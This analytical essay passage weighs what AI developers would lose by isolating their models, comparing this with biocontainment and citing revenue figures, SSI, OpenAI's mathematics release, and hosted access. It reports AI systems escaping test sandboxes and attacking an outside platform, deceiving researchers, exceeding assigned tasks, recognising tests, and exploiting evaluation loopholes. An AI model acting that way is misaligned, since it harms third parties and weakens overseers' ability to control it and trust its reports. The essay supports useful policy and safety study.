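Gwern's economic argument is that people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for a person who checks the result and carries it out. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If a better AI then does its part in six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes, and removing the person would make it 11 times faster. If the person's step takes a share *h* of the original time, improving the AI can never speed up the job by more than a factor of 1/*h*, a limit known as Amdahl's law. In his example,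 a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so even a perfect algorithm can only make those decisions twice as fast.

People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a computer, the humans at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

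He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A model that chooses its own training examples, or decides how long to work on a problem, learns more than one that receives a fixed set of data. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice. But the proof leaves out the harm an agent's actions could do, and a buyer who doesn't trust an agent to hold back might reasonably prefer the tool.

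This second argument is weaker against isolation than against tools, because many of the actions Gwern describes take place inside the computer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which it could have done in a sealed building. An isolated system would lose only the actions that reach outside, such as searching the live internet or asking users whether an answer helped.

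The strongest reply to the economic argument is probably Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as the opposing case. Drexler expects many specialised services, each with a limited task, to do together what people would want from a general agent. One system might write a program, another test it and another look for security holes, while people decide what the program is for. Businesses might find such services cheaper and easier to control. The reply is strong because customers wouldn't have to give up automation. For example, a trading program can act without permission within strict limits on what it may buy.

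*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that developers are building agents because users want them. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its own code in September 2026. But companies still usually restrict which files and accounts an agent can access.

Isolation is expensive whichever of them is right. If Drexler is right, developers could manage without general agents, but they would still need customers, and their services, like general agents, would work on customers' data and connect to customers' software.

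### What developers earn

Many published revenue figures are annualised, meaning they scale up the income of a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this gives a much larger number than its income over the previous 12 months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Mint report the actual amounts from Anthropic's filings for its share sale. The highest figure for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, comes from a September 2026 report by the news site Axios, which relied on unnamed sources.

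| Developer | Period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $6 billion | Annualised |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Annualised |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Annualised, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | Annualised |
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | Actual |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Annualised |
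| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Actual |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Actual |

The filings provide a check on the annualised figures. Four times Anthropic's revenue for April to June is about $46 billion, close to the annualised figure for May. Four times the next quarter's revenue is about $68 billion. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue growth slowed to about 47 per cent in that quarter, from about 144 per cent in the one before.

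ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had put the number of people using any of the leading systems each week at 700 million or more. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so user numbers are a poor guide to income. But a free user may subscribe later or see advertisements, and neither can happen if the system is isolated.

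### How much of the income would isolation take?

Anthropic sells access to Claude and very little else, so it would lose nearly all its revenue if no outsider could use its models. OpenAI would probably lose almost as large a share, since its subscriptions, fees from software developers and advertising all depend on people using its models.

Google and Meta would lose a much smaller share of their income, because they earn most of their money from advertising on services that existed before these models. Judging by current income alone, they had the least reason to connect their systems to the public, but both did. They may have expected large future sales, or feared that rivals would take their existing customers. A developer's present AI revenue can therefore understate what it thinks it would lose.

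Lost revenue can also overstate the loss. A developer without customers wouldn't need the computers that answer their questions. If *R* is revenue, *E* is total operating expenses and *f* is the share of those expenses that would disappear, then the company loses

*L* = *R* − *fE*.

Anthropic's operating expenses for July to September were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan. If half of those expenses would have disappeared, *L* is about $8 billion a quarter, or $33 billion a year. If three-quarters would have disappeared, *L* is about $15 billion a year. The value of *f* depends on how the company divides its computing between customers and research.

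Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so by this formula it would have been slightly better off closing completely (*f* = 1). But its expenses include research and training that it expects to pay off later. Its net losses are an even worse guide to what it would give up. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but much of that came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

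Future income could matter more than any of these amounts. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Their spending can't keep growing that fast for long, but a developer that isolated its models today would also give up whatever growth remains.

The earlier inequality compares *L* with the harm and penalties the owner would bear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unisolated system had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that destroyed the company, and that the company was worth $1.5 trillion. Its shareholders' expected loss would be $15 billion a year. With *L* at $33 billion and no penalty, they would be better off if the company kept selling, even if the disaster cost everyone else far more.

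Anthropic doesn't have to decide on financial grounds alone. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors. So Anthropic could probably isolate a model at great expense without breaching its duty to shareholders. It would still have to pay for the computing it has ordered, and each long contract it signs makes that harder.

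### Compared with a high-containment laboratory

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, the US government's replacement for Plum Island, has BSL-4 rooms large enough for cattle and cost about $1.25 billion to build. Anthropic took in roughly that much revenue every seven days between July and September 2026. The smaller Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, which also works at BSL-4, cost about $174 million, slightly less than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

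These figures give only a sense of scale, because the price of a laboratory is part of the cost of containing pathogens, whereas Anthropic's revenue is roughly what it would forgo by isolating its models. They also omit the laboratory's running costs and what an isolated developer would spend on security, including separate networks, guards and staff checks.

The comparison also omits the benefits. Taxpayers fund the Kansas laboratory without expecting a profit because it may prevent an outbreak among livestock. Nobody has put a comparable dollar figure on the harm that isolating an AI system might prevent.

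A fairer comparison is probably how much of its useful work each owner could continue in isolation. A BSL-4 laboratory already does nearly all of its work under containment. With its present business, Anthropic could continue very little of its work unless it found a way to sell what its models produce without giving customers access to the models.

### Safe Superintelligence, a company without customers

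Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best test of whether a developer can survive without selling access to its models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its website announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people at a broad range of tasks. The founders said this plan would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) quotes them as saying it would let them "scale in peace".

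Investors funded the plan. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that SSI raised $1 billion within four months. It raised another $2 billion in 2025. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* describes SSI as a company of about 20 people, valued at $30 billion, that had said it would release no products until it had developed superintelligence. Later reports put the valuation at $32 billion.

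In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested a further $5 billion in SSI. SSI still had no product but expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Singh puts the total raised at $8 billion, while *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts it at $7 billion.

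In August Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, which has invested in SSI, wrote that he had been trying what would be the year's most important new model. He didn't name the developer, but 机器之心 reported signs that it was SSI, and another investor had said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. SSI does not appear to have released one by early November. Releasing one before it has built superintelligence would be a change from its original plan.

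SSI has therefore spent more than two years without customers, but $8 billion would cover Anthropic's operating expenses for only about six weeks. Singh describes 29 new research laboratories, fewer than 35 per cent of which had released commercial products. Together they raised $23 billion over two years, while Anthropic's customers paid it $33 billion in nine months. Investors can support a small research group, but nobody has shown that they would fund a system as large as those of the leading developers if it earned nothing.

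Their money is also a bet on future sales. Suppose that investors gave SSI a one-in-ten chance of succeeding within five years and wanted a return of 30 per cent a year. To justify a valuation of $32 billion, a successful SSI would have to be worth

$32 billion × 1.3⁵ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $1.2 trillion.

The odds and the return are invented, but any plausible numbers would require the company to become very valuable. It could be worth that much only if it eventually sold something or if a company with customers bought it. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and then hired Gross.

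Nvidia has another motive for investing in SSI. 余 (2026) writes in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's. Nvidia may therefore recover some of its investment through chip sales even if SSI never has a customer.

So the investments show that a developer can afford to postpone sales, but not that it can afford to give them up. A delay may be enough if the developer uses it to make its system safe, but it helps much less if the system will still be dangerous when the investors want their money back.

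SSI is also a limited test because a company without customers may not have isolated its systems. JNS reports that job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks signals. This rule protects the company's secrets from visitors, but it doesn't show whether SSI's models can reach the internet.

### What developers learn about safety from deployment

Isolation could make dangerous faults harder to find, because developers find them by watching people use their systems. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that laboratory research can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. He compared this with aviation, where engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes.

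Small tests can easily miss rare failures that appear in wide use. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation, the failure would happen about 1,200 times in a week. Health officials had the same difficulty with the live polio vaccine, which paralyses so few people that no trial of ordinary size could have measured the risk.

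Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The main reply is that users suffer the failures the developer learns from. That may be acceptable when a model gives bad advice about a spreadsheet, because the user can recover and the developer can fix the fault. It makes no sense when nobody could reverse the failure. Unreliable tests also count against release as much as for it, since a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more reason to keep it in-house.

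Developers can also learn a good deal without customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found weaknesses in their test environment, got out and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as 余 recounts. OpenAI discovered this behaviour in an internal test. Better isolation would have let OpenAI learn much the same thing without harming another company.

Isolation would still deprive a developer of safety knowledge. The public should care about that loss more than the developer does, because other companies and their users benefit when a developer publishes what it finds. But the need for safety knowledge justifies far less contact with the world than the need for revenue does. A million conversations would be enough to reveal most faults that occur once in 100,000, and the next billion would mainly reveal the same ones again, while a company's income grows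 with every customer it adds.

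## Can AI's value be taken out while the system stays inside?

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an AI model that nobody outside the company could use. Similarly, a maker of killed vaccine sells the doses and keeps the live virus. If developers could earn most of their money by releasing only a model's output, the value lost to isolation, *L*, would be small for AI too, and much of the contrast with pathogens would disappear.

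A developer can also let its own staff use a model, sell access to it, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. With hosted access, customers use the model on the developer's computers without getting the weights. The table lists these arrangements from most closed to most open.

| Arrangement | What leaves | What stays | What the developer earns | Hazards that remain |
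|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing checked results | Proofs, designs, reports | The weights and all use of the model | Mostly reputation so far | Missed errors, dangerous knowledge, accidents inside |
| Use inside the company | Later products that the model helped to make | The weights and all direct use | Faster research | The model acting wrongly on the company's own computers |
| Hosted access | Answers, and actions through tools | The weights, and the power to cut a customer off | Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue | Misuse, unauthorised actions, copying through outputs |
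| Published weights | The whole model | Nothing that the developer can take back | No fee for each use | All of the above, with no way to recall the model |

### Publishing the results and keeping the model

The manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They form 372 families of related results, or about nine families for every 100 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

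Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42 per cent of the main results had one in late November. Somebody still had to read the written arguments for the rest.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the release, but that counts only the problems found within days.

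Experts can't check the rest quickly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been closer to the practice of a vaccine factory, which tests a batch before shipping it.

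OpenAI had managed this on a smaller scale. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each came with a formal proof. By the time the model had produced 722 manuscripts, it was producing mathematics faster than OpenAI could formalise it.

OpenAI put the manuscripts online for free. In September it had used the same model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that carries a $1 million prize. At its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in that much from customers about every eight minutes. Publishing the manuscripts probably helped its reputation and fundraising, and it also advertised a future product, because OpenAI says it is "working to responsibly release the model". So OpenAI kept the model back while preparing to sell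 it, and has not tried to fund itself from the results.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort shows that a developer can get something valuable from a model under restrictions. According to Code Newsletter, about 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours, and OpenAI said it kept up monitoring and isolation throughout. The statement doesn't specify how strict the isolation was. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to isolation, because a model needs little from outside except the problem. A model that answers a company's customers or repairs its software needs a steady supply of fresh information.

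Companies might eventually sell checkable results, such as chip designs or candidate drugs. No one knows how much of AI's value can be separated from the system in this way. To match the 98 per cent in the earlier vaccine example, Anthropic would have to replace nearly all of its current business with sales of results.

### Using the system inside the company

Anthropic said in September that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. Its August risk report was more cautious about the benefit. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That means Claude was saving less than six months on each year's worth of work, which is still a useful lead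 over a rival.

A developer could use a model it considers too dangerous to sell, and then sell something else the model helped make. In that case the value looks separable from the model, much as it is when a BSL-4 laboratory keeps the Ebola virus and sends out a vaccine.

AI research mostly produces more AI. An Ebola vaccine is far less dangerous than the Ebola virus, but a new AI model may well be more dangerous than the model that helped build it. The developer must then decide again whether to keep the system inside, this time with a more capable one. Using a system internally separates its value from its hazard only if the resulting product is safer than the system, as a new medicine would be.

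Supervision also limits what the developer gains. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the slowdown Gwern predicted for any process with a person in it. The company could work faster by checking less, so internal use creates some pressure to loosen controls even without customers.

Keeping a model away from customers does not isolate it. A model that writes a company's code works on the company's computers, and a fault in it may pass to the successor it helps to train. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that AI systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside computers without authorisation in 2026.

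OpenAI responded with something close to biocontainment. It paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI says that tighter security in its research environments had already "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This is strong evidence that a developer will accept expensive isolation for a system in training. But that expense is part of the running cost, *C*. OpenAI can keep a model offline during training and still sell the finished version with internet access, so it loses time but hardly any of the product's value. Similarly, a factory that makes killed vaccine can contain the live pathogen and still sell the vaccine.

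### Hosted access for a few customers or for everyone

Most of the money comes from hosted access. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* lists the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. A job with 100,000 tokens in and 20,000 out costs $1.60, which would pay a reviewer on $50 an hour for about two minutes. The developer can't afford to have a person check every answer, so it has to rely on automatic filters.

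Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, it was trying to reduce the risks of abuse by malicious users and of unauthorised actions by the model itself. A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's ability by collecting a large number of its answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic says it is trying to stop this practice, which is called distillation.

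Developers can reduce these hazards by choosing their customers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software security flaws, to about 150 organisations in April 2026. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and kept the new Mythos 5 restricted.

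Access has widened since October. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November and which share the same underlying model. Fable has filters that block high-risk security work and most biology research, and a less capable model answers the blocked requests. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through a product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

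Anthropic is also making the filters less intrusive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. A developer loses sales when its filter blocks honest customers, so it has a commercial reason to make the filter more accurate, but also to make it too lenient.

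The arrangement resembles the separate rules for bulk botulinum toxin and the diluted medicine made from it, except that every Fable customer uses the full model through a filter. Someone who got past the filter could use abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for verified organisations.

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level of concern in its safety rules, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it announced that a group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have full access, although OpenAI regarded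 sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore gave up some income it wanted, but it started selling the rest of Astra in September.

Later in September OpenAI shelved an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises press reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

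A business wouldn't want to buy an agent with those faults, so OpenAI may have been withdrawing a poor product as much as a dangerous one. The decision to limit Astra's cyber functions is better evidence of a sacrifice, because those functions worked and customers wanted them.

### Does hosted access count as containment?

Toby Shevlane makes the best-known case for hosted access as a safeguard in *Structured Access* (2022). He argues that a developer should keep control of its model and let people use it without giving them the weights, so that it can restrict harmful uses and stop users from altering the model to remove the restrictions. On this view, the important barrier is around the weights.

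The physicist Max Tegmark disagrees. In a 2023 *TIME* essay, he listed things that developers of powerful AI should have avoided and accused the industry of doing all of them. The list includes connecting the system to the internet and offering a public API, which lets other people's programs use the model. Tegmark therefore counts ordinary hosted access as one of the ways developers gave up on isolation.

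The disagreement is largely about which hazard matters most. Hosted access helps a great deal if the danger is that criminals will copy a model and strip out its safeguards. It also lets the developer withdraw a faulty version within hours, whereas nobody can recall a live vaccine virus once it is spreading between children. Hosted access helps much less if the danger is that the system itself will do something harmful. Unlike the boxing that early writers proposed, a hosted service can have a billion users, and customers connect it to their own files and software.

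Limited hosted access falls in between. A developer can check each of 150 known organisations and investigate anything odd. But those organisations may still give the model access to important computers, and defenders have to do so if they want it to find and fix flaws in those computers.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models are becoming better behaved. It gave them more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened enclosure, most of which a model could complete only by going outside. Mythos 5.2 went outside in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The result is less reassuring because the 5.2 models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

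### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back. The model can then spread by copying, as a released virus does, although people have to make the copies.

A developer that gives its model away can't charge for each use, so it needs another way to benefit. Meta can afford to do this because it has advertising income. The Daily AI Digest reports that Meta returned to downloadable models in August, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a capable personal agent. Some commentators suspected that Meta was releasing models openly because it had fallen behind. That would make economic sense, since a company with few paying customers for its model loses little by giving it away and may take customers from rivals.

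Published models are not far behind the best private ones. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, found that the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. Its ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic scored 1,503 and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, scored 1,424. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about

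1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 61 per cent

of the time. General ratings like these may hide larger differences in specialised work such as finding security flaws.

The case for isolating a model is weaker if a similar one is already free to download. Isolation then prevents less harm, just as containing polio in laboratories prevents less harm while the wild virus still circulates in Pakistan. The developer also loses more by isolating its model, because customers can switch to the free one. Both effects are weakest for a system that is well ahead of all others, and such a system is also likely to have the greatest unknown hazards.

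### Why most AI output can't be tested like a vaccine

A manufacturer of inactivated polio vaccine can test for live virus before selling the vaccine. Technicians add samples of the killed virus to living cells that poliovirus can infect, and watch for signs of damage. The test can miss live virus, as the Cutter vaccine showed. If one dose in 1,000 contained live virus, a test of 3,000 doses would miss it about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Testing more doses reduces that chance.

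Sampling works here because the manufacturer mixes the liquid, so one part of the batch is much like another. But an AI model's answer depends on the question, and an attacker will look for questions that make the model fail. A model may also be able to detect a test and behave differently, which killed virus can't do.

A formal proof is in one respect easier to check than a vaccine, because Lean examines every step and nobody has to rely on a sample. But the people using Lean still have to make sure they have stated the right problem, as noze points out. If a mathematician wants to prove something about a class of numbers but types a condition that no number satisfies, Lean will accept the proof, because there are no numbers for which the claim could fail.

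Lean also differs from the vaccine test because it checks only whether an argument is correct, not whether it is dangerous. A proof that a widely used code is easy to break could pass every check and still do great harm. Similarly, a customer can confirm that a security flaw found by Mythos is real, but a confirmed flaw is what an attacker would want. Someone has to decide who receives such results, because no computer check can make that decision.

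Much of the rest has no decisive test even for correctness. TechSpot explains that developers like to train models on mathematics and code because a proof passes or fails and a program runs or doesn't, while creative work and ethical questions are harder to judge. Tests only partly settle whether code is correct, because a program can pass them all and still contain a fault that nobody thought to test for or that somebody put there deliberately.

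Actions are harder still, because when a model sends a message or changes a file through a tool, the effect may be over before anyone has looked at it. The developer could hold each action until a person approves it, but that brings back the delay customers pay to avoid, and the person may not understand what the action will do. Developers can also run an agent on a copy of a customer's files first. This works for tasks like reorganising a spreadsheet, but much less well for negotiating with another company, which the developer can't copy.

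AI's value is therefore easiest to separate from the system in narrow technical work that clearly passes or fails, as long as the result isn't itself dangerous. Most of what customers buy today isn't work of this kind.

### How much developers gave up, and for how long

In 2026, developers held back systems they could have sold, though only for a short time. Commercial value therefore did not always lead to immediate release.

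| System | Restriction | What came next | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 organisations from April | Fable 5, for the public, in June | About two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | More safety testing from 7 August | Public release in September, with full cyber functions limited | About a month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November | About seven weeks |
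| The model behind the mathematics | In use by 8 September, unreleased | Still unreleased in late November | More than eleven weeks so far |

The losses were also limited. OpenAI kept selling the existing Astra after it shelved the new one, so it lost only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 would have made between its planned launch in October and 17 November. The limits on Mythos and on Astra's cyber functions have lasted longer than the delays, but they cover a small part of what the two companies sell, and some of the customers who are allowed access pay for it.

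OpenAI had good financial reasons to accept a delay. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, so a scandal that lowered that figure by 1 per cent would have cost its owners $12.5 billion. At the reported rate of nearly $70 billion a year, OpenAI's total revenue for seven weeks is about $9 billion, and the sales it gave up were probably a small fraction of that. A modest chance of a scandal could therefore have justified the decision, even without any concern for harm to the public.

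The same calculation wouldn't support keeping a valuable model isolated for years. Lost sales would grow every month, and investors who value the company for its future income would begin to lower their valuation because of the delay. The 2026 cases therefore fit the earlier inequality quite well. Developers held back the functions that looked most dangerous when the loss was small or temporary, and nobody has yet shown that they would accept a large, lasting loss.

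How much a developer loses by isolating its system also depends on its competitors. Customers can switch if it acts alone, but they have nowhere better to go if every leading developer does the same. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Such a mechanism would reduce each company's loss from isolation, but only if the companies and governments involved could detect cheating.
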